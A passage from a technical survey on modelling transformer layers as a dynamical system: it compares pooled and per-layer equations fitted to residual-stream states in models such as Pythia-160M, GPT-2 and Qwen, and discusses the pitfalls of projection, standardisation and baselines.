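To reduce the number of coordinates, researchers usually project states onto principal components, the directions along which the cloud of states varies most. Sarfati and colleagues computed a separate set for each layer. To map a state from layer t to a later layer, their equation takes the state's coordinates in layer t's basis, multiplies each by the ratio of the cloud's spreads at the two layers, and uses the results as coordinates in the later layer's basis. The stretch factors mean little unless reported with the bases, because all the rotation is in the change of basis.

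If all layers share one fixed basis, coefficients at different depths refer to the same directions. If every layer uses the same invertible change of variables z = Tx, the matrix A becomes TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Kayal and Dashti rescaled their states with one such transformation for all layers, and the error of their linear fit did not change.

A fixed basis still has to represent every layer fairly, and simply pooling the states of all layers, as Fernando and Guitchounts did in *Transformer Dynamics*, can let the layers with the longest residual vectors dominate it. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) found that the length of the residual vector grows across the layers they analysed by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

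Quemy dealt with this by centring each layer's cloud of states and dividing it by its radius, then computing 16 components from the pooled states of 8,000 tokens. Quemy then projected the original, unscaled states onto these components. The rescaling therefore affected which directions the basis contains, but the variables in the equation kept their original scale.

The 16 components retain 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at layer 0, compared with 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output. An equation fitted to the first transition therefore covers only a small part of the variation among the embeddings.

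### Standardising each layer changes the rule

Researchers often go further and fit the equation in standardised variables,

z(l) = (x(l) − μ(l)) / r(l),

where μ(l) is the mean of the states at layer l and r(l) their radius. Because μ and r differ between layers, this change of variables itself depends on depth. If the true rule is x(l+1) = A(l) x(l) + b(l), the rule for z is

z(l+1) = [r(l) / r(l+1)] A(l) z(l).

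The offset b(l) has disappeared, and the matrix has a new factor that depends on the layer.

Standardising can hide real differences between layers. If layer 0 multiplies a single coordinate by 3 and layer 1 multiplies it by 1.2, the radius grows by the same factors, so both layers have the standardised rule z(l+1) = z(l).

Standardising can also make identical layers look different. Suppose every layer doubles coordinate a and leaves b alone, and both coordinates start with mean 0 and variance 1. The radius grows by a factor of 1.58 at the first layer and 1.84 at the second. In standardised variables, the first layer therefore multiplies a by 1.26 and b by 0.63, while the second multiplies them by 1.08 and 0.54.

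You can undo the standardisation by multiplying the linear coefficients by r(l+1)/r(l) and the quadratic ones by r(l+1)/r(l)², then expanding the centred terms, which changes the linear and constant coefficients again. Anyone who keeps the standardised form should publish μ(l) and r(l) for every layer and count them among the quantities that vary with depth.

Dhor and Chen instead modeled the growth by adding the logarithm of the vector's length to their library, and they fitted each layer separately. The largest growing eigenvalue was then 1.137 in GPT-2 small, 1.107 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.291 in Qwen3-8B-Base, close to the measured growth per layer of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. In a pooled fit, though, the same term could stand in for the layer index.

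### Attention from other tokens

The simplest way for an equation for one token to handle the other tokens is to remove them. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed their derivatives by passing each last-token vector alone through an isolated copy of the layer, so the token could attend only to itself. The resulting derivative matrices are exact for a text of one token but omit the effect of context.

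Sarfati and colleagues treat the missing context as noise. They add a random vector to their linear prediction. Its coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with a variance that grows by about 20% per layer. They stress that the network itself is deterministic; the noise represents everything that cannot be determined from one token's position. Such a model can reproduce the spread of many paths, but not the direction in which a particular context pushes a particular token.

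Dhor and Chen record what attention adds to the token and treat it as an input, u(l). With ψ(x) for the list of library terms, their equation is

ψ(x(l+1)) = A ψ(x(l)) + B u(l).

The input may need few coordinates. In the middle of Qwen3-8B-Base, attention's additions have an effective dimension of about 11, out of 4,096.

This input is not truly external, because attention also depends on the token's own state. In each of the three models, Dhor and Chen found some direction of u that correlates strongly with the state (0.82 to 0.96), although the state explains only 8% to 22% of u overall. Write u = Γψ(x) + v, where v is the part that the state does not explain. Then

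A ψ(x) + B u = (A + BΓ) ψ(x) + B v.

Both sides give the same predictions, but the matrices multiplying the state mean different things. A describes the motion with attention's addition held fixed, while A + BΓ also includes the part of attention that can be predicted from the state. When Dhor and Chen switched from one to the other, the eigenvalues changed by 5 to 9 times their difference between two halves of the data. A report of such a fit should therefore say which matrix it gives.

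### The fit to Pythia-160M

Quemy ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles through the model, each cut off at 128 tokens, and recorded the thirteen states from the embedding to the output. Averaging these states over each token's occurrences, and dropping tokens with fewer than five, left 25,268 mean paths. The means are unreliable for rare tokens. Quemy checked this by splitting each token's occurrences at random into two halves and comparing the averages of the halves. The noise was 40% of the typical distance between tokens for a token with five occurrences, compared with 2% for tokens with more than a thousand.

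In the 16 shared coordinates, the model for each transition is

z(l+1) = z(l) + a_l(z(l)) + noise with covariance D_l(z(l)).

The function a_l is the drift, the predictable part of the step. Both a_l and D_l differ from layer to layer, so this is one rule per layer, with attention from other tokens partly averaged out and partly absorbed into the noise. Quemy estimated the drift in three ways:

- affine: a matrix and an offset, fitted by least squares;
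- quadratic: the same regression with all products of two coordinates added, which gives 153 coefficients per coordinate;
- nearest-neighbour: the average step of the 64 training states closest to the current one.

Quemy fitted on 80% of the tokens and scored the predicted steps on the rest. This tests the rule on new tokens but not on new texts, because the same articles contribute to the averages of both groups. With individual states, it is safer to hold out whole texts. It is also worth varying the split. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found that R² typically changed by 0.001 or less between random seeds on fixed data, but by 0.024 on average (one standard deviation) when different blocks of the data served as the test set.

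The quadratic drift beat the affine one at all 12 transitions, with a median R² of 0.83 against 0.69. The number of components made no difference to the count of wins:

| Components | Coefficients per coordinate (quadratic) | Median R², affine | Median R², quadratic | Transitions won by quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 12 of 12 |
| 16 | 153 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 12 of 12 |
| 32 | 561 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 12 of 12 |
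| 64 | 2,145 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 12 of 12 |

On the larger Pythia-410M, the quadratic drift again won 24 out of 24 at 8, 16 and 32 components, but only 9 at 64. Quemy had just 9,549 training paths for this model. Cutting the Pythia-160M data to the same number reduced the quadratic drift's wins at 64 components from 12 to 4, so the drop on Pythia-410M is due to the amount of data, not to the network.

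Nearest neighbours beat the affine map at 11 of 12 transitions with 16 components, but at only one with 64 components. With more components, the distance to the 64 nearest states grew from 11% to 28% of the cloud's radius, so their average step became a poor estimate of the step at the point itself.

Quemy also compared the estimators by the probability they assign to the held-out steps, and the result depended as much on the noise model as on the drift. When both models assumed independent noise in each coordinate, nearest neighbours won all 12 transitions. When only the affine model could use correlated noise, it won 8. Even a model that did not depend on the state won 3 transitions once it had correlated noise. When both models had correlated noise, nearest neighbours again won all 12. Comparing drifts by likelihood is therefore fair only if the noise has the same form in each model.

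### Curvature that comes from the projection

The quadratic could fit these means better even if the layers were linear. Suppose a layer adds 0.5c to coordinate a, which is a linear operation, and c equals a² for every state that occurs. Someone who records only a will find the rule "step = 0.5a²", but its curvature comes from the relation between a and c across those states.

In general, let y = Px be the kept coordinates and let Bx be the full step. The best prediction of the projected step is then PB E[x | y], where E[x | y] is the average full state among those that share y. The prediction is linear in y if this average is. According to *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010), the average is linear for clouds with elliptical contours, which include the normal distribution, and most low-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional cloud look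 nearly normal. But principal components are not typical projections, because they are chosen for their large variance. Checking the coordinates in pairs is not enough either, because nonlinear relations can be present even when every scatter plot looks linear (*Dimension reduction for nonelliptically distributed predictors*, 2009).

To measure the effect, Quemy built an artificial flow by fitting an affine map to each transition in all 768 coordinates, applying it to the real states, and adding the leftover error of another randomly chosen token as noise. Although this flow is affine, the quadratic drift still won all 12 transitions in the 16 shared coordinates, by 88% of its margin on the real data. It won none when Quemy replaced the real states with a normally distributed cloud that had the same mean and covariance. Most of the curvature in the 16-component fit therefore comes from projecting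 a bent cloud. At 64 components, the artificial flow reproduced less than half of the real margin.

The same control is useful for other properties of the drift. Quemy asked how much of the drift runs down the slope of a potential and how much circulates. The best cubic potential left 4% to 45% of the explainable drift as circulation, depending on the transition. The artificial affine flow gave nearly the same range, 3% to 42%, so the circulation comes from the linear part of the map. A flow that used only the symmetric part of each matrix cannot circulate in the full space, but in 16 coordinates 1% to 23% of its drift still seemed to be circulation. One reason is that the dropped coordinates correlate with the kept ones at individual layers, so the fitted coefficients include part of the dropped coordinates' effect.

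Quemy also tested whether layers push tokens towards regions where tokens are dense. If the drift were a positive-definite matrix times the gradient of the log-density, its inner product with that gradient would be positive at every state. The product was positive for 48% of tokens, and for 49% when Quemy paired each step with another token's gradient. The idea therefore fails for every such matrix.

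### What averaging over contexts removes

To avoid the projection, Quemy also compared affine and nonlinear maps in all 768 coordinates. A quadratic library would need 296,065 terms, so Quemy used a neural network for the nonlinear part. On the mean paths, the affine map explained 57% to 91% of the step's variance, and the network added only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points. Since a network may miss some of the nonlinearity, Quemy planted a known nonlinear term in the data, and the network recovered about 55% of it. After correcting for this, the non-affine share of the step is about 3%.

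On 64,000 individual states, the same method gave a median of 17%, ranging from 2% to 25% across transitions. The layers are the same, so the averaging must have removed most of the difference.

For example, in one dimension, if the step is 0.2x + sin(2x) and a token's states in different contexts are normally distributed around their mean m with standard deviation 1, then the average step is 0.2m + 0.135 sin(2m). Averaging leaves the linear part unchanged but shrinks the sine term to about a seventh of its size, because its peaks and troughs partly cancel. A nearly affine fit to context averages is therefore weak evidence that the layers themselves are nearly affine.

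Whipp measured the feed-forward networks of Pythia-160M separately, on individual tokens. The best affine map explained 45% of the output's variance in the second layer, 99% in the last, and between 65% and 95% in most layers. These figures are not directly comparable with Quemy's, which include attention, but they confirm that some layers are substantially nonlinear on individual states. Whipp then added a low-rank quadratic term, which usually raised R² by less than 0.01, and never by more than 0.13, across 36 layers of three models. For individual states, adding a few products of coordinates to the library may therefore recover little of what an affine map misses.

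Whipp also shows how a poor numerical method can make a linear relationship look nonlinear. In the second layer of GPT-2, a linear map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached an R² of 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution reached 0.95. Gradient descent is very slow here because a few coordinates have far larger variance than the rest. A nonlinear model that trained faster would appear to fit much better, so a fair comparison requires computing the affine baseline exactly.

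### Why the simulated tokens bunch together

Finally, Quemy started held-out tokens at their real first states and ran the fitted equation through all 12 transitions, drawing new noise at each one. The simulated tokens were too close together, with a spread 0.53 times the real one in the middle of the network, 0.87 times just before the final transition and about a quarter after it. On a control process whose spread should stay constant, the same procedure doubled the spread, so the procedure does not by itself shrink it.

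The likely cause is that the noise is not independent from layer to layer. If a token's context or identity pushes it in the same direction at every layer, the pushes add up, whereas independent pushes partly cancel. Twelve independent pushes of standard deviation 1 give a total spread of about 3.5, but if each token keeps the same push for all twelve steps, the spread is 12. Real tokens do keep some of their identity. When Quemy ranked them by their angle to the mean direction, the ranks at the first and last states had a correlation of 0.76.

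Quemy tested this by giving each simulated token the whole sequence of residuals (real step minus predicted step) from one real token, leaving the drift and the overall size of the noise unchanged. The simulated spread was then 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread at the eleven layers before the final transition, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 times for independent draws. The final step, which includes the normalisation, still halved the simulated spread.

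This repair uses residuals from real paths, so it shows what the equation lacks without adding it. A usable version would need a term that stays fixed along each path, perhaps estimated from the token's first few steps. Correlating each token's residuals between layers before any simulation would show whether such a term is needed.

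## Testing whether the coefficients differ between layers

Quemy gave each of Pythia-160M's 12 transitions its own coefficients, so that fit doesn't show whether separate coefficients were necessary. One can test this by fitting the same library twice, once to all transitions together and once to each transition alone, and comparing the results on texts used in neither fit. The published results seem to conflict. Dhor and Chen found that separate rules predict clearly better, but Kayal and Dashti found that a single linear map for all layers explains about 99% of the next state through most of the network.

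### The procedure

With 16 coordinates, a second-order library has 153 terms. One rule for all layers then has 16 × 153 = 2,448 coefficients, and using a separate rule for each of 12 transitions brings the total to 29,376.

1. Set aside some whole texts for testing.
2. From the remaining texts, estimate one pooled coefficient matrix Ξ and a separate matrix Ξ(l) for each layer.
3. On the test texts, predict every step from the true state before it. Record the squared error of the pooled rule, the per-layer rules and the identity baseline, layer by layer.
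4. Divide the training texts into two halves and fit every layer on each half. Compare the differences between layers with the differences between the two halves of one layer.
5. Check that the gain from separate rules exceeds what 26,928 extra coefficients would bring by chance.

The pooled coefficients are a weighted average of the per-layer ones. Write Θ(l) for the library evaluated at layer l's training states, and G(l) = Θ(l)ᵀΘ(l). Least squares gives

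Ξ = [Σ_l G(l)]⁻¹ Σ_l G(l) Ξ(l),

and on the training data

pooled squared error − per-layer squared error = Σ_l ‖Θ(l) (Ξ(l) − Ξ)‖².

A difference between two layers' coefficients matters only if it changes the predicted steps for states that occur, and only by as much as it changes them. If the states hardly vary in some direction, the coefficients for that direction can differ greatly between layers and the pooled rule will still lose almost no accuracy.

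The weights G(l) can be very unequal. If the state vector is 4.3 times as long at the end of the network as at the beginning, a late layer's linear terms count about 18 times as much as an early layer's, and its quadratic terms about 340 times, so the "average" rule mostly describes the late layers. One remedy is to divide both sides of each layer's equations by the typical size of that layer's unexplained step before pooling. Unlike standardising the states, this leaves every Ξ(l) unchanged, and it gives the pooled rule a better chance of fitting the layers with small states.

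### Two layers that cancel

Suppose layer one multiplies a single coordinate by 1.05, layer two multiplies the result by 0.95, and the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The steps are 0.05x and −0.05x. The states before layer two have variance 1.1025, so that layer gets slightly more weight, and the pooled coefficient is

(0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 1.1025) / 2.1025 = −0.0024.

| Rule | Share of the next state's variance explained | Share of the step's variance explained |
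|---|---|---|
| Identity baseline: no change | 99.75% | 0% |
| Pooled: step = −0.0024x | 99.75% | 0.2% |
| Per-layer: steps 0.05x and −0.05x | 100% | 100% |

The pooled rule scores 99.75% but describes neither layer, since one layer expands the state by 5% and the other shrinks it by 5%. The identity baseline scores just as well without fitting anything, so the high score is not evidence that one equation describes both layers.

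The same effect explains the high linearity scores that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported. They centre the states before and after a layer, scale each set to unit size, and subtract from 1 the smallest squared error that any linear map leaves. Suppose a layer's update, measured on the centred states, is a tenth as long as the state and at right angles to it. Predicting no change then gives a score of 1/1.01, or 0.99, whatever the layer computes, and the best linear map scores at least as high. Razzhigaev and colleagues also partly attribute the high scores to the small size of the updates.

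The strength of the identity baseline, which predicts no change, depends on the layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively* (2026) measures the length of each layer's update relative to the length of the state it is added to, in models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia families. The first few layers and the final ones contribute much more than those in between. The baseline is therefore hardest to beat in the middle of the network, which is also where fitted maps have their highest reported scores, so results should show the baseline next to the fit at every layer, not just an average over all layers.

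Leaving out the identity baseline can also mislead in the other direction. Kayal and Dashti compared their linear map with kernel DMD, a nonlinear version of the method, on five exam subjects. The linear map had an average relative error of 0.190, and the kernel versions had errors between 0.64 and 11.83. They concluded that the nonlinear method does not help. But the identity baseline had an error of 0.245 on those subjects, so every kernel fit did worse than predicting no change. Such poor fits are little evidence that the layers are linear.

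The ratio of the pooled error to the per-layer error is the same for both targets. Comparing each error with the baseline shows how much of the motion each rule captures.

### Paying for the extra coefficients

Held-out error already includes the error from estimating extra coefficients. If a regression estimates p coefficients from n equations with noise variance σ², the expected error on new data is about σ²(1 + p/n). Quemy's training set has 20,214 tokens. For each coordinate, fitting a separate rule to each transition therefore adds 153/20,214, or 0.76%, of the noise variance to the expected error. A pooled rule adds 0.06% because it is fitted to 12 times as many equations. If all 12 transitions really shared one rule, the per-layer fit's error on the test texts would be higher by about 0.7% of the noise variance. If its error is lower instead, the extra coefficients capture real differences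 between layers.

If the pooled fit predicts better, the layers may still have different coefficients. With 64 coordinates there are 2,145 terms, and the prediction error added by estimating them separately for each layer rises to about 11% of the noise variance. The comparison misses differences between layers that would reduce the error by less than this. Repeating the comparison on half the data shows whether this is happening. If the per-layer fit improves relative to the pooled fit when all the data are used, the pooled fit was winning only because there was too little data.

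Information criteria put an explicit price on coefficients and need no test set. *Model selection for dynamical systems via sparse regression and information criteria* (2017) uses them to choose between candidate equations, along with cross-validation. For a regression with m equations, k coefficients and residual sum of squares S, the Akaike criterion is, up to a constant,

AIC = m ln(S/m) + 2k,

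and the version for small samples adds 2(k+1)(k+2)/(m − k − 2). The model with the lower value wins. For one coordinate of the Pythia-160M fit, m is 12 × 20,214 = 242,568, and k rises from 153 to 1,836 when each layer gets its own rule. The penalty grows by 3,366, and the small-sample term adds only another 28. Separate rules win if they lower the residual sum of squares by more than 1.4%. The Bayesian criterion charges ln m = 12.4 per coefficient instead of 2, which raises the bar to about 8%.

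Both criteria treat the equations as independent, but equations from tokens in the same text are not. In this form, the criteria also assume that all layers are equally noisy. Comparing the fits on held-out texts is safer. With either criterion, a gain that barely passes the threshold is weak evidence that the coefficients differ between layers.

An ordinary F-test for equal coefficients, which economists use to look for structural breaks, would also detect very small differences here. With these numbers, fitting separate rules would lower the training error by 0.70% by chance alone, and a reduction of 0.74% would be significant at the 5% level. With this much data, practically any two untied layers will differ significantly, so the size of the gain on held-out texts is more informative.

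### Differences between layers and between halves

Suppose each step in the two-layer example also contains random noise with standard deviation 0.1, and there are 10,000 inputs. Even the correct per-layer rules then explain only about 20% of the step's variance, because the rest is noise. But the coefficients from two fits to separate halves of one layer's data typically differ by only 0.002, while those of the two layers differ by 0.1, which is fifty times as much. We can therefore tell clearly whether the coefficients differ between layers even when R² is low and the rules predict individual steps poorly.

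Dhor and Chen draw the halves from separate source texts, because if rows are split at random, the same document can appear in both halves, which makes the sampling error look smaller than it is. It also helps to compare layer 5 fitted on one half with layer 6 fitted on the other. Then the difference between layers and the difference between halves both come from fits to equally many inputs with no text in common. Fits to the same texts would share some of their errors, since the same tokens pass through both layers.

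Comparing coefficients directly can be misleading. If two library terms nearly always rise and fall together, the regression can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions, and the coefficients will differ sharply between halves. One can instead apply the rules fitted to the two halves to the same states and compare the predicted steps.

### When one rule gives different coefficients

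Per-layer coefficients can differ even when the layers compute the same function. For example, two layers far apart in a network might both have the step 0.1x², with states spread evenly around 1 before the first layer and around 3 before the second. Straight lines fitted to the two layers would have slopes of 0.2 and 0.6, whereas fits using a library that includes x² would give the same coefficients for both.

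This problem arises in many transformers because attention and the feed-forward network normalise their input vector, so the update depends on the state's direction and barely on its length. If two such layers have identical weights, and the states reaching the later one are 4.3 times as long but otherwise the same, both layers add the same vectors. A linear fit to each layer would then give the later one coefficients less than a quarter the size of the earlier one's, even though the weights are the same.

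Enlarging the library is a partial check, since differences of this kind should shrink as the terms get better at describing the shared function. A more direct check is to run the whole test on simulated steps that follow the same rule at every layer. This involves fitting one flexible rule, such as a small neural network, to the transitions of all layers together, then applying it to the real states at each layer and adding leftover errors from that layer. The simulated layers share a rule but keep their own distributions of states, so any difference the test finds is a false positive. Quemy uses the same idea, with an artificial affine flow, to measure curvature that comes from the projection.

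The opposite error is also possible, because a pooled rule can work out the layer from the state and hide a real difference.

The layers may differ only in the constant vector each one adds. Such constants account for most of the motion in Pythia-160M, where Quemy found that a translation shared by all tokens makes up 76% of the step's squared length in the median transition. An intermediate model can test this by giving each layer its own 16 offsets while all layers share the other 152 terms, for a total of 2,624 coefficients. If it predicts nearly as well as fully separate rules, the layers differ mainly in the constant vector they add to all tokens and respond to differences between tokens in much the same way.

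Quemy didn't fit a pooled rule that depends on the state, but two of the baselines are relevant. One predicts each transition's own average step, with its own spread, and the other uses a single average and spread for all transitions. The first gave a held-out step a log-likelihood 23 to 74 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher than the second did. Adding the token's state, through the nearest-neighbour estimate, raised it by a further 8 to 29 nats. At every transition, knowing the layer raised the log-likelihood more than adding the state did.

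Much of that gap probably reflects how far tokens move rather than where they go. The last transition has much larger steps than the others, so the shared spread is far too wide for the first eleven. With the shared spread, the log-likelihoods of those eleven all lie between −44 and −49, although their own spreads differ considerably. An unweighted pooled regression would have the same problem, because the last transition would dominate the fit.

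### Separate rules predict better in three language models

Dhor and Chen ran both main comparisons, of prediction errors and of coefficients, on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Their library combines leading principal directions with random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the coordinates. Most of their experiments use 32 terms, and they reduce the input from attention to its 64 leading directions. Each residual below is the length of the prediction error divided by the length of the target, on held-out transitions.

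| Model | Residual, pooled | Residual, per-layer | Squared error, pooled ÷ per-layer | Distance between adjacent layers ÷ sampling error | Growth in vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.433 | 0.263 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

Dhor and Chen give the penalty for pooling as 39%, 22% and 16% of the pooled error. Relative to the per-layer error, the pooled rule's error is 65%, 28% and 19% higher.

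This is good evidence that a single matrix in this library is an average over layers that differ, because the transitions are new and the gaps are far too large to come from the number of coefficients. But the residuals do not measure how much of the motion either rule captures, because the target is the library evaluated at the next state, most of which may be carried over from the current one, and no identity baseline is given.

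These results are not enough to conclude that layers differ less in larger models. The three models come from different families, with 12, 26 and 36 layers, and the library suited some better than others. Dhor and Chen deliberately did not tune the Fourier features for Qwen3-8B-Base's wider states, and the features became unstable in its deepest layers. That may have raised the per-layer error there and narrowed the gap.

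For the second comparison, they paired the eigenvalues of adjacent layers' matrices to make the distance between them as small as possible, then divided that distance by the distance between fits to two halves of one layer's data. The median ratios are the 3.2, 12.0 and 6.1 in the table. GPT-2 small has the smallest ratio, although it has the largest gap in prediction error. The ratio measures how clearly the data resolve a difference, so it can't be read as the size of the difference, because it also rises when the sampling error is small.

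"Adjacent" layers are neighbours among those whose states were stored. They are not necessarily consecutive in the network, because the experimental protocol specifies three depths per model, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the network.

A distance larger than the sampling error is also weak evidence that two layers' coefficients differ. Dhor and Chen compared copies of Pythia-160M that share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random initialisation. The distance between copies exceeded the sampling error in all nine comparisons. Even for the closest pair it was 4.6 times the sampling error, a higher ratio than for GPT-2 small's adjacent layers. Part of the distance may be real, since the copies have different weights. But Dhor and Chen attribute the excess to the library, which they fit to each model and which describes the layers only approximately. This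 adds an error that both halves of a data set share and that more data does not remove. The same error could inflate the distances between layers, especially in the two models whose state vectors grow more than fourfold. The simulated control described above would measure by how much.

The growth in length alone does not show that the rule changes between layers, because a single rule that multiplies every state by 1.13 at each layer makes states 4.3 times as long after twelve layers. Dhor and Chen cite the growth for a different purpose, to explain why no single distribution of states holds at all depths and why they fit each layer to its own distribution.

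The largest eigenvalue matches this growth once the library includes the logarithm of the vector's length. But growth by a constant factor g adds ln g to the logarithm at each layer, which alone would give an eigenvalue of 1, not g. The match is evidence that some combination of terms grows at about the measured rate. Because each layer is fitted separately, the match doesn't show whether the layers share that rate.

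### One linear map for a whole network

Kayal and Dashti fitted only the pooled model, with one matrix of rank 100 for each exam subject. They score each transition by R² = 1 − (relative error)², where the relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the next state. The average over subjects varies strongly with depth:

| Transition | R² of the pooled map |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
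| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

Predicting the zero vector scores zero on this scale, and it is a much weaker baseline than the identity prediction. An R² of 0.99 corresponds to a relative error of 10%, which the identity prediction also reaches wherever the update is a tenth as long as the next state. Kayal and Dashti report the identity baseline only as an average over depth. Their map improved on it by 20% to 25% on each of the five subjects, but we can't tell which layers the improvement comes from.

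The average error also doesn't show where the map fails. Converted back to relative errors, the values are about 1.02, 0.81 and 0.72 for the first three transitions and 0.52 for the last. These four of the 36 transitions make up close to half of the summed error.

At the first transition, the pooled map does slightly worse than predicting zero. Kayal and Dashti read this as strong nonlinearity in the step from the token embeddings into the network. That may be right, but the pooled regression would also fit a perfectly linear first layer badly if that layer's matrix were unlike those of the other 35, or if the embeddings were short compared with later states and so had little influence on the fit. Fitting a linear map to the first transition alone would separate nonlinearity from these two explanations. Quemy fitted each transition separately in Pythia-160M, and an affine map in 16 coordinates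 explained 73% of the variance in the first step but only 49% in the second. This is a different model, and the paths are averages over contexts, but the result shows that a linear rule of its own can describe a first transition quite well.

The profile across depth looks much the same in all seven Qwen and Llama models that Kayal and Dashti tested, with a median R² per transition between 0.987 and 0.998. These results show only that one linear map per subject predicts the next state better than assuming no change does. The map therefore captures some of the motion that many transitions share or that can be predicted from the state. No per-layer fits are available to show how much it misses.

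### What the topic fingerprints show

Kayal and Dashti use the pooled map mainly to compare subjects. From each subject's matrix they take the 50 modes that contribute most to its paths, and treat the subspace these modes span as the subject's fingerprint. They measure the similarity of two fingerprints by the angles between the subspaces.

The fingerprints are reproducible. When each subject's 100 prompts were split into halves and a fingerprint was computed from each, the nearest match in the other half belonged to the same subject 97% of the time, against 2% by chance. Related subjects also tend to have similar fingerprints. For 72% of subjects, the nearest other fingerprint came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, against 24% by chance. Some similarities cross categories. For example, college computer science, econometrics and computer security all have machine learning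 among their nearest neighbours.

None of this requires the layers to share a rule. If A(l) is the best linear map for layer l, and C(l) is the sum of xxᵀ over the subject's states there, the full-rank pooled matrix is

A = [Σ_l A(l) C(l)] [Σ_l C(l)]⁻¹.

This average is well defined, and two samples of prompts from one subject will give nearly the same result. It also differs between subjects whenever their states differ, even if every layer applies the same matrix to both. A subject can therefore have a distinctive fingerprint even if the network processes all subjects in the same way and only the vectors it receives differ.

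The fingerprints may depend little on motion. With 100 modes, the full rank of the map, the subspace is the set of all states the map can output, so the choice of modes makes no difference. Yet this subspace sorts the subjects as well as the 50 selected modes do, with 72% having a nearest neighbour in the same category in both cases. Because neighbouring states are so similar, the map's possible outputs should lie close to the main directions of the subject's own states. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with static summaries, such as a subject's average state, which might recover the same groupings.

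### Why the two results are compatible

Both findings also appear in the two-layer example, where a pooled rule explained 99.75% of the next state although the layers did opposite things. When each layer changes the state only a little, a pooled rule can predict the next state accurately even if separate rules for each layer give a large gain.

The published figures fit this pattern. On the scale Kayal and Dashti use, Dhor and Chen's pooled fit to Qwen3-8B-Base would score 0.92 and their per-layer fit 0.94. Separate rules remove 30% of the pooled fit's squared error, but the scores are so close that a single rule would look adequate from them alone. The two studies use different models and regression inputs, so their scores don't measure the same quantity. Their results are still compatible, because Kayal and Dashti compared their map with no change, while Dhor and Chen compared theirs with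 separate maps.

The missing comparison on Qwen2.5-3B would need no new data. One subject's 100 prompts are too few to fit each layer separately, but the 57 subjects together supply 5,700 states per layer. If these states are projected onto 100 components shared by all layers, each row of an affine map has 101 unknowns and 5,700 equations, which is enough to hold out several subjects entirely.

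## Whether neighbouring layers are similar enough for a differential equation

Dhor and Chen found that separate rules for each layer predict better than one pooled rule, but they did not find how the rules change from layer to layer. A differential equation dx/ds = F(x, s) can describe the layers if the rules' coefficients change gradually along the network. If the coefficients jump at every layer, the values of F between layers are arbitrary, and a discrete rule for each layer is safer.

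### The error of the interpolating equation

Sander and colleagues bound the distance between a network and a differential equation built from it. Take a network whose layers add (1/N) f(x, w(l)), as in the opening section, and write x_l for its state after l layers and x(s) for the solution of dx/ds = φ(x, s) from the same starting point. Here φ can be any smooth function that agrees with each layer at that layer's own depth, φ(x, l/N) = f(x, w(l)). Then

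‖x_l − x(l/N)‖ ≤ C_N (e^L − 1) / (2NL).

- N is the number of layers.
- L limits how fast φ varies with the state: at any given depth, two states a distance r apart have rates of change that differ by at most Lr. The factor (e^L − 1)/L allows for later layers enlarging earlier errors, and it tends to 1 as L goes to 0.
- C_N is the largest length that ∂φ/∂s + (∂φ/∂x) φ reaches, over all depths and over a bounded region of states that contains the path.

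The expression inside C_N is the second derivative of x(s), the acceleration along the path. Euler's method ignores acceleration within a step, which adds an error of at most C_N/(2N²) per step and C_N/(2N) over N steps, before counting how later steps enlarge earlier errors. For the opening section's example, dx/ds = −x with twelve layers, L and C_N are both 1. The bound including this enlargement is 0.072, and the actual error is 0.016.

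C_N has two parts. The term (∂φ/∂x) φ arises because the state moves, and it is present even when all layers are identical. The term ∂φ/∂s arises because the rule changes with depth. If φ joins neighbouring layers by straight lines, then between layers l and l+1

∂φ/∂s = N [f(x, w(l+1)) − f(x, w(l))],

because the whole difference between the two layers has to fit into a depth of 1/N. This factor N cancels the 1/N in the bound and leaves half the difference between neighbouring layers. If that difference is itself about 1/N, the error shrinks as the network gets deeper. If it stays fixed, so does the bound, however many layers there are.

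Suppose the steps of a trained network without the factor 1/N all have about the same length and add up to a path of length T. Suppose also that neighbouring layers, given the same state, make steps that differ by a fraction r of the step length. The term for change with depth then contributes rT/2 to the bound, before enlargement. This is 5% of the path length when the steps differ by 10%, and half of it when they differ by 100%.

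We cannot determine how similar the layers of a real network are from the bound, or from a derivation that assumes they are similar. In *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026) show that a scaled transformer block agrees with a differential equation up to an error of order 1/N² per layer, but they assume that the layers' attention and feed-forward maps are samples of fixed functions that change with depth at a bounded rate.

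### Alternating weights

Sander and colleagues give a small example in which the error never shrinks. The weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer computes f = w². Since every layer adds 1/N, a network that starts at 0 outputs 1. Now interpolate the weights. Between two layers, w runs in a straight line from 1 to −1 or back, so w² falls to 0 and rises again, and its average is

∫₀¹ (1 − 2u)² du = 1/3.

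The equation therefore outputs 1/3. The gap of 2/3 is the same for 10 layers and for 10,000, even though no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

But all these layers compute the same function, so interpolating the functions instead of the weights gives dx/ds = 1, which is exact. Depth equations also interpolate the functions, because they are fitted to the layers' steps.

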